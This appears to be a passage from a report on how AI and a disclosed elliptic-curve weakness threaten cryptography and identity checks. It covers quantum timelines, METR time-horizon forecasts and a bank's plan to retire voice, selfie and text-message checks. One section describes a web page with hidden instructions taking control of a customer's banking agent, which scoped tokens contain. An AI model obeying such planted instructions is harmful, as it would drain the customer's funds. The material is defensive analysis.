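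How much time a pause provides depends on how far behind the competitors are. A Reuters source mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days, while Mowshowitz guesses about a year. He thinks a halt at the top three companies could provide anything from a few months to two years. Anthropic and OpenAI might complete their own migrations in that time. But the US government's deadline for moving its most important systems to post-quantum signatures is the end of 2031, so a pause would have to last several times longer than any of these estimates to cover that migration.

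The pause also has a drawback that grows with time. Confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on attacks having failed, and the pause has stopped some of the most capable new attackers from trying. Mowshowitz adds that if the companies later resumed, they might break many things in quick succession because their models would have improved in the meantime.

Open publication also lets other researchers correct mistakes quickly. Keyfactor, which sells certificate management software, describes a mathematical argument that raised doubts about how well ML-KEM and ML-DSA would resist quantum computers. About two weeks later, three other researchers proved that the argument could not lead to an efficient attack. Only a small group can test the secret findings this way, so outsiders can't tell whether those findings are more serious than the official statements imply or much less so.

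Keeping the method secret while people migrate is easy to defend, because the method would help attackers directly. Withholding the algorithm's name is harder to justify, since the name would mainly help defenders decide which keys to replace first. It might once have helped attackers choose a target, but the NSA's list, Google's announcement and Schneier's source have already drawn everyone's attention to 256-bit curves. If the weakness is elsewhere, organisations are spending their first weeks replacing the wrong keys.

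The NSA is also an awkward choice to control this information, because it breaks codes as well as protecting American systems. If it had the right to see discoveries first, it could exploit a weakness before anyone else could repair it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer, and many cryptographers will be reluctant to take the agency's word after Dual_EC_DRBG.

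### How the quantum preparation helped

Preparation for quantum computers had given organisations replacement algorithms to move to. If NIST had waited for clearer signs of a quantum computer before starting its competition, an organisation leaving elliptic curves in December 2026 could have moved only to longer curves or to RSA. It was partly luck that the replacements did not share the weakness. But NIST had required its candidates to resist ordinary computers as well as quantum ones, and any algorithm that resists Shor's algorithm has to use mathematics quite different from that of RSA and elliptic curves.

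The hybrid's clearest benefit is protecting recorded traffic. If attackers can now break Curve25519, they still can't read connections that used the hybrid, provided that ML-KEM holds. That covers most human visitors' connections to Cloudflare, including those recorded well before anyone outside the companies and the government knew of a problem. Engineers switched on the hybrid to guard against future quantum computers, but it works equally well against this attack, which they had not foreseen.

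The preparation helped least with signatures, because planners had left them until later. Many organisations will now have to migrate their certificates twice, first to P-384 or RSA and then to ML-DSA.

The outcome would also have been worse if AI had found a practical weakness in structured lattices instead. That is plausible, because two of the year's public results concerned lattices. SLH-DSA would still have been available for signatures, but HQC, the intended backup for ML-KEM, was not ready. Hybrid connections would have kept their classical protection, while systems that used ML-KEM alone, as the NSA had long preferred, would have had no standardised post-quantum method to move to. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that agility is a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

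## Why AI threats are harder to date than quantum ones

The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 surprised almost everyone, although experts had spent years estimating when quantum computers would threaten the same kind of cryptography. Those estimates are rough, but they start from a known attack and a machine whose progress engineers can measure. AI forecasters have no comparable machine to measure, and some of the attacks they are trying to predict have not been described yet.

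### How uncertain the quantum date is

Shor published his algorithm in 1994, and later researchers extended it to elliptic curves, as *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) recounts. The remaining task is to build a machine that can run it. A quantum computer's basic units, its physical qubits, make errors too often for a long computation, so engineers plan to combine many of them into each logical qubit, which is far more reliable. Researchers can work out how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates an attack needs. Toffoli gates are the three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time. By assuming an error rate, researchers can convert these counts into a number of physical qubits and compare it with existing machines.

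The estimated number of qubits needed to break public-key cryptography has fallen quickly. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits, each making an error about once in 1,000 operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) lowered that estimate to under a million. For 256-bit elliptic curves, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates fewer than half a million.

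| Year of estimate | Target | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | about 6,200 | 2.6 billion | 20 million |
| 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | about 1,400 | 6.5 billion | under 1 million |
| 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 1,200 | 90 million | under 500,000 |

The 2025 method uses more than twice as many gates as the 2019 one, so it saves qubits partly by running a longer computation. Theoretical progress alone halved the required number of qubits about every 17 months between 2019 and 2025, so the threat date would have moved closer even if engineers had built nothing new. The number also depends on the type of hardware, so a planner who tracks only one type could miss the first to become a threat. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a much lower figure for machines that use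 individual atoms than Gidney and Ekerå gave for superconducting circuits.

Each year Michele Mosca, who devised the inequality for deciding when to start a migration, and Marco Piani ask experts how likely a cryptographically relevant quantum computer is within various periods. The experts answer by choosing a range for each period. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), the low ends of their ranges for the next ten years averaged about 19%, and the high ends about 34%. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* surveyed 26 experts, who thought the timeline had accelerated. The averages rose to 28% and 49%, according to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, and half the experts put the chance at roughly 50% or more. Mosca and Piani work for a post-quantum security company, which benefits if people expect an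 early date, but the drop in the estimated number of qubits needed is a good reason for the experts to have changed their minds.

Quantum forecasts therefore leave a planner with a wide range of dates, and that range can shift noticeably within two years. AI forecasts have to be at least as good before anyone can use them in the same way.

### Measuring AI progress by the length of tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in March 2025 as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", or 50% time horizon for short. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

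1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

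where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

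The March 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace then increased. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

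These tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They don't measure how well AI can imitate a face or voice, or how well it can find weaknesses in cryptographic mathematics, so extending the trend doesn't forecast either ability. The trend is most relevant to finding software flaws, such as a bug in a login server.

Even for software, some doublings of the time horizon take more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 20-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than three-minute ones, while difficulty rose steadily beyond half an hour. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

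### What the doubling rate means for a migration

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one of METR's two rates continued throughout a migration:

| Migration time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.7 doublings, about 100,000-fold | 8.6 doublings, about 380-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7 doublings, about 3-fold | 0.9 doublings, under 2-fold |

Over five years, the two rates give very different results. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on the new tasks. The slower rate multiplies that by 380, to about five years of one person's work. The faster rate multiplies it by 100,000, to about 1,400 years, which is so far beyond anything METR has tested that the calculation is of little use for planning. Over six months the two results differ by less than a factor of two, so an organisation that can replace a check in that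 time hardly needs to know which rate is right.

Uncertainty about the doubling time makes dates harder to forecast than errors in measuring today's horizon do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift a forecast date by only about four months. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

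A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work horizons grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that real-work horizons grow much more slowly, which would make the delay longer over time.

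The larger gap for identity checks is that nobody knows what AI horizon, if any, would be enough to defeat one. If a help desk's procedures would fail against an AI with 100 times today's horizon, reaching that point would take 6.6 doublings, or two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one. But the figure of 100 is invented, and no one has a method for estimating the real one.

### Whether anyone knows the attack in advance

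Researchers have worked out the quantum attack in detail. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof, produced with help from AI agents, that a quantum algorithm can recover a P-256 private key with probability at least two-thirds, using about 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates. That is many more gates than the best estimate for curves of this size, so the proof gives an upper bound on the resources needed. Nobody can write a similar specification for an undiscovered flaw in an algorithm's mathematics, because describing the flaw would require finding it first.

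The people who installed voice checks knew that a good enough copy of a customer's voice would pass, but they had no equivalent of the estimates of how many qubits it would take to break encryption. They had no figure for how good the copy had to be or how far the best software was from producing it. A bank can partly make up for this by measuring how often current voice clones pass, but it can't tell from a low pass rate this year how soon the rate will rise.

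Cryptography can also be broken by attacks nobody anticipated. SIKE was designed to resist Shor's algorithm, but a different attack broke it using a single core of an ordinary processor. So the quantum date is easier to estimate only as long as nobody finds a better attack first, and AI makes finding one more likely.

### One threshold or many

A sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves alike, so one date covers most of the public-key cryptography in use. The AI threat to identity systems depends on many abilities, which improve at different speeds. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that models answering without writing out their reasoning have a time horizon of only about three minutes, which has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming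 and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where computers can check answers.

AI has improved more slowly at work that calls for judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An identity team can infer little about one of these abilities from a trend in another, and none of the trends measures whether a live face swap holds up when the user turns sideways.

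General AI ability also has no agreed unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. A small gain in score might make no practical difference, or it might be enough to make an attack work. Attackers also don't need a high score. A criminal whose voice clone passes one time in 20 could get into about 50 accounts from a list of 1,000 customers.

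No single scale fully measures progress in quantum computing either, since a machine's size, error rate and speed all matter. Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography also takes only about a seventieth as many gates as breaking RSA, so quantum computers may not break both at the same time.

AI's many thresholds give an identity team more dates to estimate, but the earlier failures also provide some evidence about the later ones. When voice clones start to defeat a bank's voice line, the bank has a reason to test its video check before criminals move on to it. The first working quantum attack would leave much less time, because the same quantum computer would soon threaten certificates, passkeys and software updates everywhere.

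### Progress inside companies

AI companies use models they haven't released, and outsiders learn about them late and incompletely. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full would not have settled how much AI was speeding up the research.

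Governments might also hide progress in quantum computing, particularly if an intelligence agency had a working machine. But such a machine would need unusual equipment and a large specialist staff, which other governments might notice. A company can use computers it already runs to discover that an AI model has a new ability.

Secret progress matters less to some defenders than to others. A fraudster who phones a bank's help desk uses software that is on sale or free to download, so the bank can mostly plan around public models. An organisation targeted by foreign intelligence agencies has to assume that its attackers may have a stolen model or an unannounced one of their own. For a mathematical weakness, the attacker needs only the method, which may be short enough to email, so this distinction no longer applies.

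### How soon ordinary criminals get the capability

The first quantum computers able to break RSA will be rare and expensive, so a shop's customers might be safe for years after the first government key is broken. New AI abilities reach ordinary criminals much sooner. *Mythos-Class Frontier Models as System-Level Disruptors in Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Campbell, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download trail the best commercial ones by about three months on average, though by five to 22 months on some benchmarks.

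For AI, the threat dates for a foreign ministry and a shop may be only months apart, so a planner can't count on a long period in which only the most capable attackers have the tool.

Companies can slow the spread of AI capabilities somewhat. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could look for flaws in their own software first. Owners of quantum computers, by contrast, could speed up access by renting out their machines over the internet, as cloud companies already do with smaller ones.

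AI tools spread quickly, so defenders get them too. A bank can download a voice-cloning program and find out this week whether its phone line accepts a cloned voice. Nobody can run the equivalent test on an RSA key, because no quantum computer able to break one exists yet. Defenders can therefore tell that some AI threats have arrived, even though they could not have predicted when.

### Whether defenders keep pace

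AI can help defenders directly, whereas a quantum computer would not help a bank protect its logins, because post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary machines. AI can search code for old algorithms, trace which programs depend on them and write the changes. Campbell projects that this could shorten the post-quantum migration to two to four years for the most exposed systems, compared with five to ten years for a small organisation and 12 to 15 or more for a large one. Campbell bases this projection on what the models can do, since no large organisation had completed a migration this way at the time of writing in April 2026.

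If Campbell is right, AI shortens the migration as well as bringing the threat date closer, so a planner has to estimate both. The time saved is limited by steps that AI can't speed up, which Campbell says include security certification, regulatory approval and hardware replacement. Suppose a five-year migration consists of three years of software work followed by two years of waiting for certificates and new devices. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the migration still takes 2.3 years.

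How much defenders gain also depends on what they are defending. In one test that Campbell describes, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two. Firefox's developers can use the same model to find and fix the bugs. A bank with early access to a better voice generator can learn that its voice check is failing, but it can't make its customers' voices harder to copy, and it has no equivalent of ML-DSA to switch to. Defenders are therefore more likely to keep up where the remedy is a software repair than where the check depends on how something looks or sounds.

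### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest AI time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that the new Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

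Cotra's correction now looks like a larger error than the original forecast. Kinniment and colleagues reported a figure of up to 27 hours in November, and Faisal's account of the same update gives about a working week. Both are much closer to the first forecast than to the second. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks, and the 12-hour estimate was already very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

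Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two hours. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, also overestimated the pace. Its creators' own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

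The same group's later forecasts show how quickly opinions can change. The forecasters track two milestones: when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and when it would make the same choice about its researchers.

- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the programming milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
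- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made only small changes and felt somewhat more confident.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected the research milestone in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The November change came from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Eleven days later, Naam argued that the data from OpenAI and Google showed such forecasts to be far too aggressive. These are well-informed people who publish their reasoning and corrections, and they still disagree about both the dates and what the evidence measures.

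Predictions of a slowdown have been no more reliable so far. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted early in 2026 that the fast trend would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. By November, time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, but the forecast runs through 2027.

None of these forecasts concerns identity checks. Anyone using one to predict when remote face checks will fail would also have to guess how progress in programming or research relates to progress in faking live video, which adds to the forecast's own uncertainty.

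### Predicting failure without predicting the date

The CAPTCHA's inventors predicted in 2003 that AI would eventually solve it. They were right, but an organisation that dropped CAPTCHAs immediately would have given up a useful check about 20 years early. When CAPTCHAs did fail, the change took little more than a year.

RSA's history is similar so far. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would break it, and 32 years later it still protects much of the internet. In both cases, people could foresee the failure long before they could date it, and nobody can yet date RSA's.

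An imminent attack is easier to rule out for quantum computing than for AI. If the best machines are well short of the required qubits and error rates, a planner can rule out a quantum attack next month, barring secret machines or a sudden improvement in the algorithm. To rule out an AI ability in the same way, someone needs a test that current models fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that such tests are becoming too expensive to make. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Before the November update, METR warned that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

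An identity team can still usefully predict which checks will fail. Some checks work only because few forgers, actors or impressionists are skilled enough to beat them. AI will probably defeat these checks, since nothing about the task is known to be beyond a machine. They include most voice checks, photographed documents and remote face comparisons. Cryptographic signatures are different, because no person can forge them and better imitation won't help.

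Cryptographers usually can't predict that a mathematical weakness will break a particular mechanism, let alone when. They have long assumed that some of their algorithms will turn out to be weak, which is why NIST keeps backups based on different mathematics. But in 2025 they had no good reason to expect that 256-bit elliptic curves, after decades of study, would be under suspicion by the following December.

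## Preparing identity systems without a known date

An identity team that can tell which checks will fail, but not when, needs a plan that doesn't start from a date. In a trigger-based plan, an organisation works out in advance how quickly it can withdraw each check and which observed capability will make it do so. For example, a bank might start withdrawing face videos as soon as free software fooled the check in more than a set share of tests, rather than setting a deadline to stop relying on them by the end of 2028, whatever attackers can do by then.

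US federal agencies already have rules that come close to this. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) let an agency use a "restricted" login method if it accepts that the risk will probably grow. The only restricted method now is a code sent over the phone network, by text or call. An agency that uses these codes must offer an alternative, warn its users, assess the added risk and write a migration plan in case NIST stops allowing them. But NIST doesn't specify what event would lead it to stop allowing them, and the agency doesn't have to measure how long its migration would take.

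### Building the plan

A bank might verify callers by voice, open accounts with a remote selfie check, text a code to customers who have lost their usual login, and use passkeys for everyday logins. To prepare, it would first list what each check assumes, worded so that a test could prove the assumption wrong. "Voices are hard to copy" is too vague to test, but staff could right away test the claim that "nobody can pass our voice check using free software and five minutes of recorded speech."

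The bank then measures the replacement time for each check with a pilot, including the time it takes to change contracts and retrain staff.

After that, the bank attacks its own identity checks whenever a major new generation of voice or video models comes out, and at least every three months. Testers use the accounts of consenting staff and try complete routes into them, including a call to the help desk. They also repeat old attacks, because a software update can reopen a gap that an earlier update closed.

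The trigger has to leave enough time for the replacement. Let *L* be the highest success rate the bank will tolerate for attackers, *d* the time in which that rate doubles, and *w* the total time the bank needs to notice the problem, decide and replace the check. It should then act when the measured rate reaches

*L* / 2^(*w*/*d*)

Suppose the bank takes its limit from NIST, which recommends that biometric login systems accept fewer than 7% of fakes shown to the sensor. Suppose also that the success rate of face swaps against the bank's selfie check doubles every four months. If the bank tests every three months, takes a month to decide and needs six months to replace the check, *w* is ten months and the trigger is about 1.2%. The system Firc and colleagues built accepted 2.8% of injected face swaps, so a similar system would already be past the trigger.

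Such a low rate is hard to measure, because the bank would need about 240 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. If it treated a single success as the trigger, it would also have many false alarms, because a product with a true rate of 0.4% would let at least one fake through in 62% of such tests. Cutting the replacement time from six months to two raises the trigger to about 2.5% and halves the number of attempts needed, so a bank that can replace a check quickly can wait for clearer evidence.

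The doubling time in this example is invented, and a real success rate may jump between two tests. The bank should start work on a replacement now if it would take longer than any warning the bank can reasonably expect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about much larger risks, compares the interval between important new AI capabilities with the time needed to respond to them. It notes that a slow response doesn't prove that existing safeguards are inadequate, since they may already cover the new behaviour. A passkey, for instance, withstands a better voice clone. The trigger should therefore concern one particular check, and the release of a more capable model should only prompt a new test.

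Finally, the bank rehearses its fallback. It could switch off the selfie check in one region for a day and count how many applicants finish opening an account another way. It would also learn whether branches have enough staff for the extra appointments and whether applicants turn up. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that some banks already plan for the aftermath of attacks involving AI agents, including how to restore customers' access quickly.

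### What the bank should withdraw now

The times and triggers below are illustrative:

| Check | Replacement time | Trigger | Fallback | Final state | Action now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice verification | 2 months | Already met | Approval in the bank's app, a code device or a branch visit | The bank never accepts a voice as proof | Withdraw |
| Remote selfie check | 6 months | More than 1.2% of face-swap attempts pass | Passport chip plus a branch appointment | A signed document plus a PIN or a meeting in person | Keep, test and rehearse |
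| Text-message recovery | 9 months | Already met for customers with another method | A second passkey, a printed code or a branch visit | Texts carry alerts only | Withdraw in stages |
| Passkeys on P-256 | 3 years | Already met; speed up if anyone shows an affordable forgery | Approvals signed with ML-DSA in the bank's app | ML-DSA passkeys only | Keep, and start changing the algorithm |

Voice verification should be the first method retired. Hong and colleagues showed that cloned voices can already pass a strict check, and NIST bans voice comparison in the logins its guidelines cover. Some banks keep the voice check and add a PIN or a security question, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. That is better than voice alone, but nearly all the protection then comes from the PIN, which the bank could ask for without storing anyone's voice.

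Recovery codes sent by text message fail in a different way, because a criminal can trick the customer into reading out the code or persuade the phone company to move the customer's number to another SIM card. AI makes both conversations easier to fake, though criminals can fake either without it. The bank can stop sending these codes to customers who have a second passkey as soon as its software allows, and set a date for ending them for everyone else. Singapore's banks took a similar approach in July 2024, when they began a three-month phase-out of one-time passwords at login only for customers who had already activated a digital token on their phones, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks in Singapore to strengthen resilience against phishing scams* (2024).

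Of the four, only the selfie check should wait for a trigger, and only if it currently passes the bank's tests. The bank should keep passkeys, but moving them to a new signature algorithm will take so long that suspicions about 256-bit curves are enough reason to start now.

### What each replacement costs

**Device-bound keys** are private keys that never leave one phone or security key. A login made with one is phishing-resistant, which NIST defines as protecting the customer from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". A typed code can't meet this definition, because the impostor site can pass it on to the real site. The main drawbacks are the price of the hardware and the risk that customers lose it. If 10,000 of the bank's customers have no suitable phone, two $30 security keys for each would cost $600,000 before postage and support. A survey reported in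 *Financial institutions stumbling into phishing-resistant MFA gaps, report warns* (Jadhav, 2026) found that banks have adopted such logins unevenly so far.

**A meeting in person** lets staff inspect a physical document and see who is holding it. Image-generation software is little help to an impostor at the counter, though a skilled document forger may still succeed. Customers may find the service poor. Which?'s *Is your bank leaving you behind?* found that only 22% of its members with a bank account were satisfied with branch banking, compared with 73% for online banking. A bank that has closed most of its branches may have no practical way to offer this fallback.

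**Government-backed digital identity** lets a bank rely on an earlier identity check. A government checks a person once and issues signed credentials, which the person keeps on a card or in a phone app called a wallet. The bank then verifies the signature instead of judging a video of the applicant. The EU's revised electronic identity law, eIDAS 2.0, requires every member state to offer a wallet. A well-designed wallet can prove that an applicant is over 18 without revealing their birthday. But if the government enrols people through a remote face check, it may issue credentials to an impostor, and every bank that trusts the wallet will accept them.

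With **call-back on a second channel**, staff who receive a request end the conversation and contact the customer using details already on file. It is aimed at frauds like the one in 2026 in which fraudsters used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram (McConvey, 2026, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*). It delays requests, and it fails if an attacker has changed the details on file. NIST therefore treats a change of phone number as the registration of a new login method, and advises checking for signs such as a recent SIM change before sending a code. A bank could also refuse large payments for a day or two after any such change. Call-back doesn't help if the customer has been deceived and confirms the payment.

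### Personhood credentials

A bank needs to know which customer it is dealing with, but many websites only need to know that each account belongs to a different human. Personhood credentials, proposed in 2024, are meant for this second task. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then gives them one.

In one common design, the person's phone creates a secret number and the issuer signs it without seeing it. When the person joins a website, the phone hashes the secret with the site's name, and the result is the person's pseudonym there. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a correctly signed secret but reveals nothing else. The pseudonym stays the same if the person tries to open a second account at that site, but it is different at every other site, so sites can't use it to connect their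 records.

Such credentials could replace CAPTCHAs, but their strength depends on how the issuer enrols people. If people can enrol remotely by video, a criminal with good face-swapping software may collect thousands of credentials. Enrolling in person brings staffing costs for the issuer and requires people to travel to a branch, which can be a problem for some.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. If the going price were $20, someone who wanted 10,000 fake accounts on a site would have to find 10,000 sellers and pay them $200,000. That would deter most spammers but perhaps not a government running a propaganda campaign. A credential can't show who is typing either, since its owner may leave an AI agent in control of the account.

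Personhood credentials would help the bank in the example only a little. It could ask applicants for one before the selfie check, so that a single criminal couldn't try hundreds of faces, but it would still have to establish each applicant's name. Many credential designs also depend on pairing-based cryptography, which was on the NSA's December list of algorithms to look for, so a new scheme should have a post-quantum version from the start.

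### Credentials for AI agents

Mills reports that large US banks have found third-party AI agents in customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission and password, though most banks' rules forbid this. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents, though it says it has seen no "rogue" ones on its platforms. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it.

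An agent with the customer's password is difficult to block because it looks much like the customer. A passkey helps at login, when the customer has to approve the request on a device, but an agent working in the customer's browser can still act after the customer has logged in. The bank should therefore ask for a fresh passkey approval before any payment to a new recipient.

It can also give agents a legitimate means of access. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that human identity systems depend on a persistent body. An agent has none, and its operator can copy it or change the model behind it overnight. The bank learns more by recording who authorised the agent and what the agent may do.

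Suppose a customer wants an agent to pay household bills. The customer approves the request with a passkey, and the bank issues a token that names the customer and the agent's operator. The token lets the agent read balances and pay existing recipients up to £50 a day for 30 days. It doesn't let the agent add a recipient, register a device or change the recovery details. If a web page with hidden instructions takes control of the agent, the agent can pay out at most £1,500, and only to recipients the customer has already approved.

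The customer also needs a way to cancel the permission. The bank could make each token last ten minutes and have the agent's software request a new one automatically. When the customer presses "remove", the bank refuses the next request, so the agent loses access within ten minutes. The customer's own login keeps working because it is separate from the permission.

These limits don't restrict agents that keep using passwords, and some will, because full access is more convenient. The bank can more easily justify blocking those agents once customers have a safer option.

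### Exclusion, privacy, surveillance and lock-in

Stronger logins can exclude people. In *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore*, O'Connor (2026) argues that banks have unintentionally made it harder for many disabled customers to reach their accounts, though he thinks the remedy is simpler than it looks. Al Menshawi (2026) reported in the newspaper *Emarat Al Youm* that banks in the United Arab Emirates cut off app access in October 2026 for customers who hadn't completed face and eye checks. Earlier, Emirati customers who didn't want to use an app could apply in writing to keep receiving codes by text message, but the banks disclaimed responsibility for any resulting fraud, according to Gulf News' *UAE banks to phase out one-time passwords by end of 2025*.

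The older checks exclude people too. One British customer who couldn't meet his bank's verification requirements believed that its voice recognition struggled with regional accents. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, the bank then said it couldn't deal with his complaint because it couldn't verify him. The service's investigator still recommended rejecting the complaint. Removing a voice check may therefore help some of the people a new login would leave behind.

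For the rest, the bank can keep a slower route open and limit what it allows. A customer who relies on text messages could still pay existing recipients, for example, but would visit a branch to add a new one. The bank should also bear the fraud losses on that route. If it passes them to customers, they fall on the people with the fewest alternatives, and the bank has little reason to make the route safer. NIST requires agencies that use biometrics to offer everyone a non-biometric alternative, which is a sensible minimum for banks too.

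The privacy objection is strongest against schemes that enrol people by scanning their bodies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that reducing people to biometric signals is dehumanising. An issuer can instead enrol people in person with existing documents. It can also delete each scan after use, but the public has to trust the issuer to do so.

The risk of surveillance is harder to address. A wallet can present a credential without telling the government which website asked for it, and zero-knowledge proofs can stop websites from linking their records of the same person. But once proving identity takes one tap, more websites will ask for it, and a government could require it for reading the news or posting an opinion. Cryptography can't hide a person's name from a website that insists on it, so a country that introduces a wallet should also pass a law limiting who may demand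 which information.

Lock-in can come from the phone maker, the password manager provider or the government that approves the wallet. The bank can reduce the problem by accepting passkeys from any maker and encouraging customers to register two from different suppliers. It can't do much about a national scheme that approves only one wallet. Supporting several identity schemes costs money and creates more places for mistakes, but it gives the bank a fallback if one fails.

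### Whether warnings can buy time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. AI companies can delay the spread of a capability, and researchers can forecast the capability earlier. She doubts anyone can stop the spread for good, because the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls quickly after the first model reaches it.

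With voice cloning, the buffer between one company developing the capability and the public getting a similar tool was a few months at most. OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second sample, in late 2022 and didn't release its cloning feature widely. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that by February 2023 Joseph Cox had used a free service from another company, ElevenLabs, to get past the voice check on his own Lloyds Bank account. He needed five minutes of recorded speech.

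OpenAI began showing the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, according to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024). In March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) publicly recommended phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts. Both steps came after Cox's test. Holding back one company's model had not kept the capability from the public, a limit OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged. "Some bad actor is going to release it", he told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 (Lichtenberg, *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, 2025).

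The warnings also had little effect on some of the organisations that most needed them:

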